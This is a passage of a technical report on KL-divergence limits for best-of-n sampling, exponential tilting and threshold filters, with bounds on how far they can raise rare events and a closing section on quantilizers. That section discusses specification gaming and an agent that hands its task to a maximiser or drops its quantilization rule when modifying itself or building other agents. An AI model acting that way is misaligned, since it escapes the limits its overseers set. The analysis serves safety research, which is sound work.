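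The probability of the highest-scoring output sets a lower bound on the gap between the formula and the true divergence. If that output has probability ε under the reference policy, the true divergence approaches ln(1/ε) as n grows, while the formula's value keeps rising. Once n is much larger than 1/ε, the gap is at least about ln(nε) − 1. If ε is 1%, the gap at 60,000 samples is at least about 5.4 nats.

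How accurate the formula is for a language model therefore depends on the prompt and the critic. Gui and colleagues argue that for a prompt such as a request for an essay, which has many diverse responses and no dominant one, each response is so improbable that the divergence almost equals its upper bound. The argument fails for a question with one short answer that the model nearly always gives. It also fails for long answers if the critic has only a few possible scores, as with a pass/fail test or a rating from 1 to 5.

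### Estimating the divergence from the winner's probability

To improve on the formula, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that also uses ε, the reference probability of the output that best-of-n returns. For a language model, ε is the product of the output's token probabilities.

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n−1)·ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + s · ln(s/ε), where s = 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ

The estimator treats the winner as the highest-scoring of all possible outputs, occupying the interval from 1−ε to 1, and everything below it as continuous. The chance that at least one of the n samples is this output is s. The estimate is close to the old formula when ε is much smaller than 1/n, and close to ln(1/ε) when n is much larger than 1/ε.

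If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring output, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL divergence. That output is usually unknown, so one instead computes d_n from the winner's probability in each run of best-of-n and averages over many runs. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that this average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support the conjecture. They prove that each run's estimate lies between zero and the old formula. This limits the noise enough that, at n = 16, the average of 100 estimates has a standard error below 0.1 nats.

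In the two-output model at n = 4, the true divergence is 0.46 nats, the estimator gives 0.50 and the formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, the true value and the estimate are both 0.69. Beirami and colleagues also tried sets of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 equally likely outputs. The true divergence levelled off when n reached roughly the number of outputs, and the estimate stayed close to it.

They then built less regular cases. One has five possible outputs, of which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the true divergence levels off near ln 4, or 1.4 nats, because best-of-n soon returns the second-best output nearly every time. It rises again only when n approaches 10,000 and the best output starts to appear in the samples. The average estimate stays close to the true divergence, but a single estimate can be far off because it depends on whether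 that batch included the rare output.

Beirami and colleagues tested a real model, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, on four prompts from Alpaca, a set of instructions. They scored each answer by the model's own log probability and, in a second run, by the negative of the answer's length. For prompts with predictable answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was already loose at about 20 samples. The new estimator stayed close to the proven upper bound, whose ε they approximated from 100 samples. These tests show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often, because the researchers chose the prompts and because a critic that prefers probable answers makes duplicates of the winner as common as possible.

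The estimate can also be far too high, because it uses the probability of the winning text rather than the probability of its score. On the maths question, if every particular wording is very improbable, the estimator returns nearly the old 1.84 nats for 16 samples, but the true figure is 0.27. Grouping answers by score and using the probability of the winner's group, which is 0.01 for correct answers and 0.99 for wrong ones, lowers the average estimate to 0.28 nats. With so few possible scores, the divergence can also be calculated directly from how often each score occurs, without the estimator.

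### A proof that covers ties and other divergences

Mroueh proves the upper bound without assuming a finite set of outputs or distinct scores. His proof starts from an exponential random variable E with mean 1. For continuous scores, E can be −ln(1−u), which increases with the score.

1. Any distribution of scores, with or without ties, is the distribution of T(E) for some function T that never decreases.
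2. Because T preserves order, the highest of n scores has the same distribution as T applied to the highest of n exponential variables.
3. The highest of n exponential variables has the density n(1−e⁻ˣ)^(n−1)·e⁻ˣ. Substituting u = 1−e⁻ˣ turns its divergence from a single exponential variable into the integral in the earlier derivation, so it is exactly ln n − (n−1)/n.
4. Applying the same function to two random variables cannot increase the KL divergence between them. This is the data processing inequality. The divergence between the two score distributions is therefore at most ln n − (n−1)/n.
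5. An output's score need not identify the output, but the same random rule can choose an output given its score under both policies. The inequality also covers random rules, so the limit carries over to the outputs themselves.

Step 5 requires that, among outputs with the same score, best-of-n keeps the reference policy's proportions. Random tie-breaking does this.

Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when the set of outputs is infinite, each output has its own score, and the cumulative distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. Continuity is the essential condition because it means that no single score has positive probability, so every interval in the earlier argument shrinks to a point and the gap disappears. A language model with a length limit can't meet this condition, so the formula isn't exact for any n above 1, but it can be extremely close.

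The data processing inequality also holds for many other measures of difference between distributions, so the same proof limits them too. For any f-divergence, a family in which one averages a convex function f of the probability ratio over the reference policy, the limit is the average of f(n·u^(n−1)) over u from 0 to 1. Mroueh works out several cases. The chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the probability ratio under the reference policy, is at most

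(n−1)² / (2n−1)

The Rényi divergence of order α, which gives more weight to large ratios as α rises, is at most

1/(α−1) · ln[ nᵅ / (α(n−1)+1) ]

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL formula. As α grows without limit, it approaches ln n, the log of the largest possible probability ratio. KL divergence in the opposite direction is at most n − 1 − ln n.

| n | KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) | Rényi, order 2 | Chi-squared | KL(π_ref ‖ π_n) |
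|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 31 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 499 | 992 |

The last column grows much faster because best-of-n almost never returns a poor output. Best-of-16 makes a median answer 2,048 times rarer, but such losses barely affect KL in its usual direction. The chi-squared limit grows roughly as n/2, while the KL limit grows only with the logarithm of n. A small KL budget can therefore allow a large chi-squared divergence.

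### Threshold filters

A threshold filter keeps an output if its score reaches a chosen level and otherwise discards it. If a fraction q of the reference policy's outputs pass, each of these becomes 1/q times as likely and the rest become impossible. The log of the probability ratio is the same for every output that the new policy produces, so no integral is necessary:

KL = ln(1/q)

Keeping the top half gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, the top 10% gives 2.30, the top 1% gives 4.61 and the top 0.1% gives 6.91. The Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every positive order, again because the ratio is constant. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, since the reference policy produces outputs that the filter removes.

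Beirami and colleagues analyse a version for use at the time of answering, which they call rewind-and-repeat. The system draws outputs one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches the threshold, so it needs 1/q draws on average. The number of draws M also gives an unbiased estimate of the divergence:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M−1)

The estimate is 0 if the first output passes and 2.83 if the tenth is the first to pass. It is correct on average because the term 1/k enters the sum only when the first k outputs all fail, which has probability (1−q)ᵏ. The expected total is therefore the sum of (1−q)ᵏ/k over all k, which is the standard series for ln(1/q). Computing the estimate doesn't require knowing q or the probability of any output.

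Best-of-n resembles a filter whose threshold changes with each batch. Keeping only outputs above a fixed threshold that admits the top sixteenth gives a KL divergence of 2.77 nats, while taking the best of 16 gives at most 1.84. The divergence is lower for best-of-16 because the chosen sample falls outside the top sixteenth 36% of the time, which a fixed threshold never allows. A filter that keeps the top tenth of each batch is between a fixed threshold and best-of-n. It can't make any output more than ten times as likely, so ln 10 is still an upper limit, but the divergence is a little lower because the threshold varies between batches.

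Ties cause a different problem for filters. The divergence is exactly ln(1/q) if q is the fraction of outputs that actually pass, but when scores are tied, there may be no threshold that passes a chosen fraction. On the maths question, no threshold selects the top 10%. Requiring a score of 1 keeps only 1% of answers and gives a divergence of 4.61 nats. A filter that fills the rest of the top 10% with randomly chosen wrong answers raises the success rate only from 1% to 10%, and its divergence is 0.14 nats rather than 2.30.

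The divergence also depends on whether the threshold is a rank or a score. Keeping the top 10% of samples on every prompt produces the same divergence on each, apart from ties. With a fixed score, the divergence can vary with the prompt's difficulty. The five questions in the earlier example had success rates from 90% down to 0.01%, so accepting only correct answers produces divergences from 0.11 to 9.21 nats, with an average of 4.30. The exponential tilt at β = 0.2 hardly changed the policy on the hardest question, but this filter changes the policy most on that question, where it needs an average of 10,000 draws to find a correct answer.

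### The critic's absence from the formulas

Neither ln n − (n−1)/n nor ln(1/q) depends on the critic. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them, or applying any other increasing function, has no effect. The advantage of best-of-n over the temperature β is that an engineer can fix the limit in advance without measuring anything. The effect of β on the divergence depends on the scale and shape of the score distribution.

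However, the formula gives the same KL divergence for good and bad critics. Reversing a critic's ranking turns best-of-n into worst-of-n, which has the same divergence by symmetry. Even if a critic gave each distinct text a fixed but arbitrary score, keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers to an essay prompt would create about 1.84 nats of divergence. There would be no reason to expect the chosen essays to be better.

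If the critic instead draws a fresh random number each time it scores an answer, the winner is a random sample from the reference policy, and the true divergence is zero, although the formula still gives 1.84 nats. Many critics lie between these extremes, such as a language model judge whose ratings vary from one run to the next. The noise makes selection less consistent and can bring the true divergence below the formula's value.

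Some methods add such noise deliberately. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(v/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the reference policy. Picking an output this way is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each v/β and keeping the output with the highest total, so the best-of-n formula remains an upper bound on the divergence for any β.

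Gui and colleagues see a benefit in controlling divergence through n rather than through an explicit penalty. A penalty relies on a KL estimate from a limited sample, and training can exploit errors in that estimate, whereas best-of-n doesn't need one. They also doubt that KL captures what people want to preserve, since answer length varied widely between their trained models in ways that the measured KL didn't reflect.

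## Tilting, best-of-n and filtering compared at equal KL

For continuous scores, best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, though not towards the critic's own score. It multiplies the reference probability of an output at quantile u by n·u^(n−1), which equals n·exp((n−1)·ln u). The best-of-n policy is therefore

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(ln u(y)/β) / Z, with β = 1/(n−1) and Z = 1/n

Best-of-n tilts by the logarithm of the quantile instead of v, at a temperature of 1 for best-of-2 and 1/15 for best-of-16. A tilted policy has the highest average of the score it tilts by among policies with the same KL divergence, so no policy with the same divergence as best-of-n has a higher average log quantile.

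The log quantile varies much more among poor outputs than among good ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises it by 0.69, as much as moving from the median to the top, while moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009.

Rescaling the critic's scores with an increasing function doesn't change their quantiles, so it doesn't change this tilt either. The same is true of a tilt towards the score if it uses the quantile u in place of the score v. At β = 1/17, for example, a tilt towards the quantile has a KL divergence of 1.83 nats from the reference model on every prompt, as long as scores don't tie. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) train models this way, ranking each answer against the reference model's answers to the same prompt before applying reinforcement learning.

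*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) equates the two densities to find when best-of-n and an ordinary tilt are the same policy. They match only when the critic's scores are a constant plus a multiple of ln u, which means that the scores have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it. For any other distribution of continuous scores, best-of-n has a higher KL divergence than the tilt at the same average score.

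### Score gained per nat

Suppose the scores under the reference policy are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Keeping the top 10% of outputs raises the average score by 1.755σ, with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-16 raises it slightly more, by 1.766σ, with a divergence of 1.84 nats. A tilt with β = 0.57σ also raises it by 1.766σ, with a divergence of 1.56 nats. The next table gives the KL divergence, in nats, that each method needs to reach the same average score.

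| Gain in average score | Tilt | Best-of-n | Threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56σ | 0.16 | 0.19 (n = 2) | 0.42 (top 65%) |
| 1.03σ | 0.53 | 0.64 (n = 4) | 1.01 (top 37%) |
| 1.77σ | 1.56 | 1.84 (n = 16) | 2.33 (top 9.8%) |
| 2.34σ | 2.75 | 3.17 (n = 64) | 3.70 (top 2.5%) |
| 3.24σ | 5.25 | 5.91 (n = 1,000) | 6.45 (top 0.16%) |

A method with the same average score as the tilt has a larger KL divergence from the reference, and the identity that proved the tilt optimal shows that the excess equals the method's KL divergence from the tilt. For best-of-16 the excess is 0.28 nats. The tilt's scores keep a standard deviation of σ, while those of best-of-16 have one of about 0.54σ, and narrowing the spread adds divergence without raising the average. As a result, the tilt returns a below-median output 4% of the time, compared with once in 65,536 answers for best-of-16. The tilt also produces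 more very high scores, with 11% of its outputs more than 3σ above the reference average, compared with 2% for best-of-16.

Comparing the methods at equal compute instead of equal KL changes their ranking. A filter that draws until an output reaches the top 10% needs ten draws on average and gains 1.755σ, while best-of-10 gains 1.54σ. Beirami and colleagues make the general point that best-of-n scores higher for a given KL divergence, while the filter scores higher for a given amount of compute.

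How much best-of-n loses to the tilt depends mainly on the upper tail of the scores. The cost of best-of-16 is 1.84 nats for any continuous distribution, but the tilt's cost for the same average score varies:

| Scores under the reference policy | Tilt's cost of matching best-of-16 (nats) |
|---|---|
| Exponentially rarer below a maximum | 1.84 |
| Uniform | 1.83 |
| Gaussian | 1.56 |
| Exponentially rarer above a minimum | 1.16 |

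When scores are uniformly distributed, the best outputs score only slightly higher than the good ones, so their ranking contains nearly all the useful information. In the last row, a few outputs score far above the rest. The tilt weights them in proportion to exp(v/β), while best-of-n picks the highest-scoring output regardless of its margin. The tilt therefore achieves a higher critic score, but this is useful only if the extreme scores are right. With still heavier tails, Z is infinite and the tilt doesn't exist, although best-of-n still works.

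Mroueh proves that when scores have Gaussian or thinner tails, the mean score can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), which is 1.92σ at 1.84 nats. For Gaussian scores, tilting reaches this limit and best-of-16 falls 0.15σ short.

### Win rate against KL

Researchers often report a win rate in place of an average score. This is the probability that an output of the new policy scores higher than a fresh output of the reference policy, counting ties as half. For best-of-n it is at most

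n/(n+1)

This is because best-of-n chooses from n outputs of the reference policy and is compared with one more output from the same policy. If no scores tie, each of the n+1 outputs is equally likely to score highest, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Ties lower this win rate. In the model with two equally likely outputs, it approaches only 75% as n grows, because half the time the reference policy also produces the better output and the comparison is a draw. Beirami and colleagues show that if all outputs have distinct scores and none has a probability above δ, the win rate falls short of n/(n+1) by at most (n−1)δ/2. The win-rate formula is therefore reliable as long as nδ is small, whereas their guarantee for the KL formula needs n²δ to be small.

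The win rate is also the average of the quantile u over the new policy's outputs. Gui and colleagues use this to find the best possible policy, which tilts the reference towards u in proportion to exp(c·u), with c set by the KL limit. Best-of-n tilts towards ln u, which is close to u − 1 when u is near 1, so the two tilts are nearly the same there. For continuous scores, the win rates at equal KL are as follows.

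| KL (nats) | Best possible | Best-of-n | Threshold filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 67.6% | 66.7% (n = 2) | 58.8% |
| 0.64 | 80.4% | 80.0% (n = 4) | 73.5% |
| 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% (n = 16) | 92.0% |

The gap in win rate between best-of-n and the best possible policy is largest at n = 2, where it is below one percentage point. Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal". This holds for win rate, which, like best-of-n, depends only on the order of the scores. If the measure is instead the average score and scores are Gaussian, best-of-16 uses 18% more divergence than the best possible policy needs to reach the same average. These formulas also compute the win rate from the critic's scores, so it doesn't show how often people would prefer the new policy's answers.

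### Theorems on near-optimality

Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why best-of-n often does as well in practice as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They consider a simplified language model that draws each of m tokens independently from the same distribution, and a critic whose score is a sum over tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), so that both methods have a limit of δ nats per token. As m grows, both produce texts with the same token frequencies, and hence the same score per token. Closeness in score then implies closeness in KL, by their earlier result on policies that nearly match the tilt. The theorem states that

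KL(π_n ‖ π_β) / m → 0

Because the divergence is divided by m, the total divergence between the two policies can stay constant or even grow, as long as it grows more slowly than the text's length. Gaussian scores behave this way, and a sum over many independent tokens is approximately Gaussian. In the first table above, the extra KL divergence of best-of-n over the tilt rises from 0.03 nats at n = 2 to 0.66 nats at n = 1,000, but falls from 21% of the tilt's KL divergence to 12%.

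Yang and colleagues also ran simulations that did not assume long texts. They drew random reference policies, and critics whose scores were the log probabilities of a second random distribution. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence of best-of-n from the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result depends partly on the choice of critic, since Gaussian scores give a divergence of nearly 0.3 nats at n = 16 however many outputs there are.

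Mroueh gives a bound for finite n. If the scores lie between −M and M, and the tilt has a KL budget of ln n, then

KL(π_n ‖ π_β) ≤ √(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) / √n

A larger budget means a smaller β, so the exponential in the bound can grow much faster than the √n in the denominator. The bound therefore doesn't show that the two policies converge. With uniform scores and n = 16, it is about 10²⁰ nats, while the true divergence between the policies is 0.62 nats. As n grows, the true divergence approaches e − 2, or about 0.72 nats. It stays above zero because the tilt's budget is set to ln n, while best-of-n diverges from the reference policy by almost a nat less, which makes the tilt stronger. If both policies diverge from the reference by 1.84 nats, the divergence between them is only 0.002 nats.

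The same care is needed when the critic has few possible scores. On the maths question with a 1% success rate, the tilt at β = 0.2 raises the success rate to 60%, with a KL of 2.09 nats. Best-of-91 has the same success rate, and because neither method changes the relative probabilities among right answers or among wrong answers, the two policies are identical. Best-of-91 therefore also has a KL of 2.09 nats, but the formula gives 3.52, which would make best-of-n look inefficient on a question where it is exactly optimal.

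Best-of-n and tilting can differ once there are three possible scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a true KL divergence of 0.42 nats and an average score of 0.24, while a tilt with the same divergence averages 0.32. Best-of-4 raises the middle output's probability from 0.20 to 0.50, making it the most common, although it scores only a little more than the worst. The tilt shifts probability mainly to the third output, the only one with a high score. Best-of-n comes close to the tilt only at around n = 50, when almost every batch contains the best output.

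### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Since nobody can sample from the tilt directly when answers are long, practical methods approximate it. Soft best-of-n does so by giving its n candidates the weights exp(v/β). The sum of these weights over the candidates, divided by n, is an estimate of Z, and as n grows at a fixed β the estimate becomes exact. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

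KL(π_β ‖ π_soft) ≤ ln(1 + C²/n)

where C is the standard deviation of exp(v/β) under the reference policy divided by its mean. The divergence therefore falls at least as fast as 1/n, and the paper shows that no faster rate holds in general. For scores between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n. Sixteen candidates are then enough to come within 0.1 nats of the tilt at β = 0.5, for any critic with that range.

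A stronger tilt needs many more candidates. On the maths question at β = 0.2, soft best-of-16 is right 13.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the tilt, because most batches contain no correct answer. With 1,000 candidates, the paper's bound on the average score guarantees a success rate of at least 56%. Sampling that many responses is impractical for serving users but not for research. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilt by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt. It treats each pool as the whole reference policy, which makes the KL divergence easy to calculate exactly but limits it to ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats.

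Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has only one setting to tune. For each answer, the system draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over these values of n gives the probability ratio

(μu + 1) · e^(μ(u−1))

The exponential factor is a tilt towards higher quantiles, and the factor in front of it changes much more slowly. For uniform scores, Khalaf and colleagues find that the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson is never more than 0.007 nats above that of the tilt with the same average score. With an average of 16 draws, the excess is below 0.0001 nats. For ordinary best-of-n, the excess is largest at n = 3, where it is about 0.023 nats.

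They argue that assuming uniform scores loses little generality, because converting scores to quantiles makes any continuous critic's scores uniform. But the conversion also changes the target. For a critic with Gaussian scores, best-of-Poisson approximates a tilt towards the quantile, and misses most of what a tilt towards the scores would save.

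## What a KL limit rules out and what it permits

Suppose the reference policy produces some event once in a million answers. A KL limit of 2 nats allows a new policy to produce it in up to 18% of answers. Best-of-19 sampling also uses 2 nats by the usual formula, but it can't produce the event in more than 19 answers per million. A KL limit constrains average scores considerably but does little to constrain how often rare events occur, which depends more on the method of selection than on the number of nats.

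### Average score

A score is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if its exponential averages are no larger than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If m is the average score under the reference policy, this means

ln E_{π_ref}[exp(λ(v − m))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ

Gaussian scores satisfy this with equality, and scores that stay within a range R satisfy it with σ = R/2. For any sub-Gaussian score, every policy π obeys the limit that the tilt reaches with Gaussian scores:

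E_π[v] − m ≤ σ√(2·KL(π ‖ π_ref))

The proof starts from the earlier result that no policy's penalised objective exceeds β ln Z. Subtracting m and rearranging gives, for any β,

E_π[v] − m ≤ β·KL + β ln E_{π_ref}[exp((v − m)/β)]

The sub-Gaussian condition with λ = 1/β caps the last term at σ²/(2β). The inequality holds for every β, so we can use β = σ/√(2·KL), which makes the right-hand side smallest. Both terms then equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is the limit, σ√(2·KL).

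The proof doesn't depend on how π was found, so a better training algorithm can approach the limit but can't exceed it. Mroueh points out that exceeding it requires a different reference model whose scores have a heavier upper tail.

He gives a second limit for sub-gamma scores, whose tails can be as heavy as those of an exponential distribution. If c is the scale of the tail, the gain is at most

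σ√(2·KL) + c·KL

Exponentially distributed scores with mean 1 have σ = c = 1. At 2 nats the limit is a gain of 4 points. The tilt gains 3.5, compared with 2 for Gaussian scores with the same standard deviation. At 8 nats it gains 10.4, compared with 4 for the Gaussian scores. The Gaussian gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so each further nat adds less, but with an exponential tail each further nat adds at least one point.

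If the score's upper tail is heavier than any exponential, Z is infinite at every temperature, and any KL budget above zero allows an arbitrarily high average score. This is most dangerous when the heavy tail consists of the critic's errors. Best-of-n still has a limit if the score's variance is finite. The gain in average score equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the score and the probability ratio, so it can't exceed the score's standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-n, the gain is therefore at most (n−1)/√(2n−1) standard deviations, or 2.96 for best-of-19, whatever the shape of the distribution.

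The square-root bound limits decreases as well as increases, and it applies to any function of the output, including true quality. If true quality is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with a constant of 1, no policy within 2 nats can be more than 2 points worse on average, even if the critic rewards the wrong things. But the constant is hard to know. If one answer in a million does a million points of harm and the rest do none, the average harm is one point, but the smallest valid constant is about 190,000.

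### Rare events

An event here is any set of outputs, such as all answers that contain working malware. Let p be its probability under the reference policy and p′ its probability under the new one. Sort the outputs into two groups, those in the event and those outside it. By the data processing inequality, merging outputs into groups can't increase the KL divergence between the policies, so

p′ ln(p′/p) + (1−p′) ln[(1−p′)/(1−p)] ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

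The left-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins. If it exceeds the budget for some p′, no policy within the budget can give the event probability p′.

A KL limit of 2 nats allows a policy to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 0.179. An approximate calculation using 0.18 shows why. The event's original probability p gives ln(1/p) = 13.8, and 0.18 × 13.8 is 2.49 nats. Subtracting 0.47 nats for the entropy of an 18/82 split leaves a KL divergence of about 2.0 nats.

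A tilt can reach this limit if the critic scores 1 for outputs in the event and 0 for all others. At β ≈ 0.081, the tilt multiplies the odds of the event by exp(12.3), or about 218,000, which raises its probability to 0.179 with a divergence of 2 nats. The average score under this critic is the probability of the event, so because the tilt is optimal, no policy with a divergence of at most 2 nats can make the event more likely.

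The highest probability that an event can reach depends on the budget as follows.

| Reference probability | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 2 nats | 8 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 13% | 39% | 100% |
| One in a million | 1.2% | 5.1% | 18% | 63% |
| One in a billion | 0.7% | 3.1% | 11% | 42% |

The limit depends on the logarithm of the event's rarity, so making the event a thousand times rarer gives little extra protection. Even 0.1 nats, which most engineers would consider a very small change, lets a one-in-a-million event become more common than one in a hundred. A quick estimate that is never too low is

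p′ ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that if very bad outcomes are unlikely under the base policy, a KL penalty ensures that they "remain very unlikely". But a KL budget of 2 nats guarantees that an event stays below 1% only if its probability under the base policy is below about 10⁻⁸⁹. A particular 300-token text can be that improbable, since 300 tokens with a probability of one half each give about 10⁻⁹⁰. However, a kind of harm usually includes a vast number of texts, and their combined probability can be far higher.

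Cohen and colleagues have a stronger case when they argue that total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event, would be a worse choice than KL. A total variation limit of 0.18 would let any event gain 18 percentage points, including one that the reference policy never produces. A KL limit at least allows smaller gains for events that are rarer under the reference policy.

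The 18% figure is a worst case. A policy reaches it only if the critic scores the event above almost everything else and the training process finds the event. A million answers drawn from the reference policy would have a 63% chance of including it at least once. However, if the 2 nats are an average over prompts, a policy could produce the event every time on one prompt in seven and leave its behavior on the others unchanged.

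For scores between 0 and 1, the square-root bound allows a gain of 1 at 2 nats. That is the largest gain possible, so the bound rules out nothing here. Mroueh notes that the same bound holds with the two policies exchanged, using the divergence in the opposite direction and the new policy's sub-Gaussian constant. In this example the opposite divergence is 0.20 nats, so the gain is at most 0.31, which is much closer to the true gain of 0.18.

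### Probability ratios

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any event by at most n. It returns one of its n samples, and if the event has probability p under the original policy, the probability that at least one sample belongs to it is at most np. The bound holds for any critic, including one that rewards only the event, and for any other rule for choosing among n samples, such as soft best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson multiplies the probability by at most μ + 1, the average number of samples.

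A threshold filter that keeps a fraction q multiplies an event's probability by at most 1/q, because each output's ratio is either 1/q or zero. A tilt multiplies it by at most

exp(max v/β) / Z

If the scores lie within a range R, this is at most exp(R/β). That bound is weak at low temperatures, and there is no bound if the scores have no maximum.

The next table compares the methods at 2 nats. For the first three rows, we assume that scores don't tie and that the event consists of the highest-scoring outputs.

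| Method | Largest probability ratio | One-in-a-million event becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold filter, top 13.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 19 in a million |
| Tilt, Gaussian scores | No limit | 2,900 in a million |
| Tilt, critic rewards only the event | 179,000 | 179,000 in a million |

Policies with equal KL can therefore have very different worst cases, which in this table differ by a factor of about 24,000. The filter and best-of-19 reach 2 nats by making many good outputs moderately more likely, whereas the tilt in the last row does so by changing the probability of a single event.

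If every probability ratio is at most C, the KL divergence is at most ln C, but a KL limit doesn't imply any useful limit on the ratios. To hold a one-in-a-million event to 19 in a million, a KL cap on its own would have to be about 0.00004 nats, which is too small to allow any worthwhile improvement. (This is also the true divergence of best-of-19 if the critic scores 1 for the event and 0 for everything else, because the scores of nearly all samples then tie.)

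Engineers who estimate KL from samples can detect such a case by plotting a histogram of the log ratios they already have. In the last row of the table, about 18% of the new policy's answers have a log ratio of 12.1, and the rest are at −0.2. The average is an unremarkable 2 nats, but the histogram would show two separate groups.

### Quantilizers

A limit on probability ratios also limits harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this in a design for AI systems that pursue a goal without maximising it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her quantilizer, which ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction. In this report's terms, it is a threshold filter whose critic is the expected utility. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

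Taylor's argument has three premises.

1. True quality is the critic's score minus a cost c(y) that the critic misses. This cost is never negative, but it can take any form and be arbitrarily large.
2. The average cost under the reference policy is at most k.
3. The filter makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as before.

Multiplying each output's cost by its new probability and adding up gives

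Σ_y π(y)·c(y) ≤ Σ_y [π_ref(y)/q]·c(y) ≤ k/q

so choosing from the top 10% of actions costs at most ten times as much on average as following the reference policy, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. Nobody has to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, sees this as the attraction of the method: one can declare a class of actions safe without trusting any individual action in it.

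Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better trade-off, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the result. If a policy makes some output more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, all of the cost might fall on that output, and the average cost would then exceed k/q. A guarantee of at most k/q against every possible cost therefore requires that no output's probability ratio exceed 1/q. Under this restriction, the policy with the highest average score gives the best outputs the full ratio of 1/q until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what the threshold filter does.

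So the best method depends on what the designer limits. The tilt gives the highest average score for a given KL divergence, and the filter gives the highest for a given maximum ratio. With Gaussian scores and a maximum ratio of 19, keeping the top nineteenth of outputs raises the average score by 2.04σ, while best-of-19 raises it by 1.84σ. However, the filter's KL divergence is 2.94 nats, compared with 2.00 for best-of-19.

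To see why the ratio matters, suppose the one-in-a-million event causes a loss of a million points and nothing else causes any loss, so k is 1. The average loss is at most 10 after a filter that keeps the top 10% and at most 19 after best-of-19, but a tilt with a KL divergence of 2 nats could raise it to 179,000.

#### Objections to the cost guarantee

The guarantee is useful only if k is small. If one answer in a million loses a billion points, k is 1,000, and choosing from the top 1% could lose 100,000 points on average. Showing that k is small is also hard, because the rarest events can contribute most of it. Even after a million harmless answers, the rate of disasters could still be as high as three per million, at 95% confidence.

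MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the base distribution. It also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and in repeated games, where the factors of 1/q from successive choices can multiply.

A separate difficulty is the premise that the critic never underrates an output. Carey relaxes it by letting the part of true quality that the critic misses be positive, up to a maximum of b, provided that its average under the reference policy is at least −k. The guaranteed loss from the missing part then grows from k/q to

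k/q + (1−q)·b/q

Suppose that k = 1, b = 10 and q = 0.1. The critic's scores might leave out a benefit of 10 points in each of 90% of the reference policy's outputs and a harm of 100 points in each of the other 10%. The reference policy's average hidden loss is then only 1 point. But if the critic scores the harmful outputs highest, the filter keeps only those, and the average hidden loss rises to 100 points, whereas Taylor's version would allow at most 10.

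Carey shows that if hidden benefits have no upper limit, only the reference policy keeps any guarantee. If instead hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes either from always taking the highest-scoring action or from copying the reference policy, and never from a quantilizer in between. So Taylor's argument fits tasks in which the critic's scores can miss serious damage but not great benefits. That assumption seems reasonable for many narrow tasks, but much less so for an agent whose ordinary actions have large and varied effects.

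Another objection is that a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to get a high score. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximiser is bizarre under the reference policy. Under the ratio limit, if the reference policy delegates in this way once in a million actions, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% does so at most once in ten thousand. *Embedded Agency* raises the related concern that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep the quantilization rule when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Both concerns depend on how often the reference policy takes such steps. If the policy writes software, it may routinely start searches for the best solution, and the ratio limit then offers little protection.

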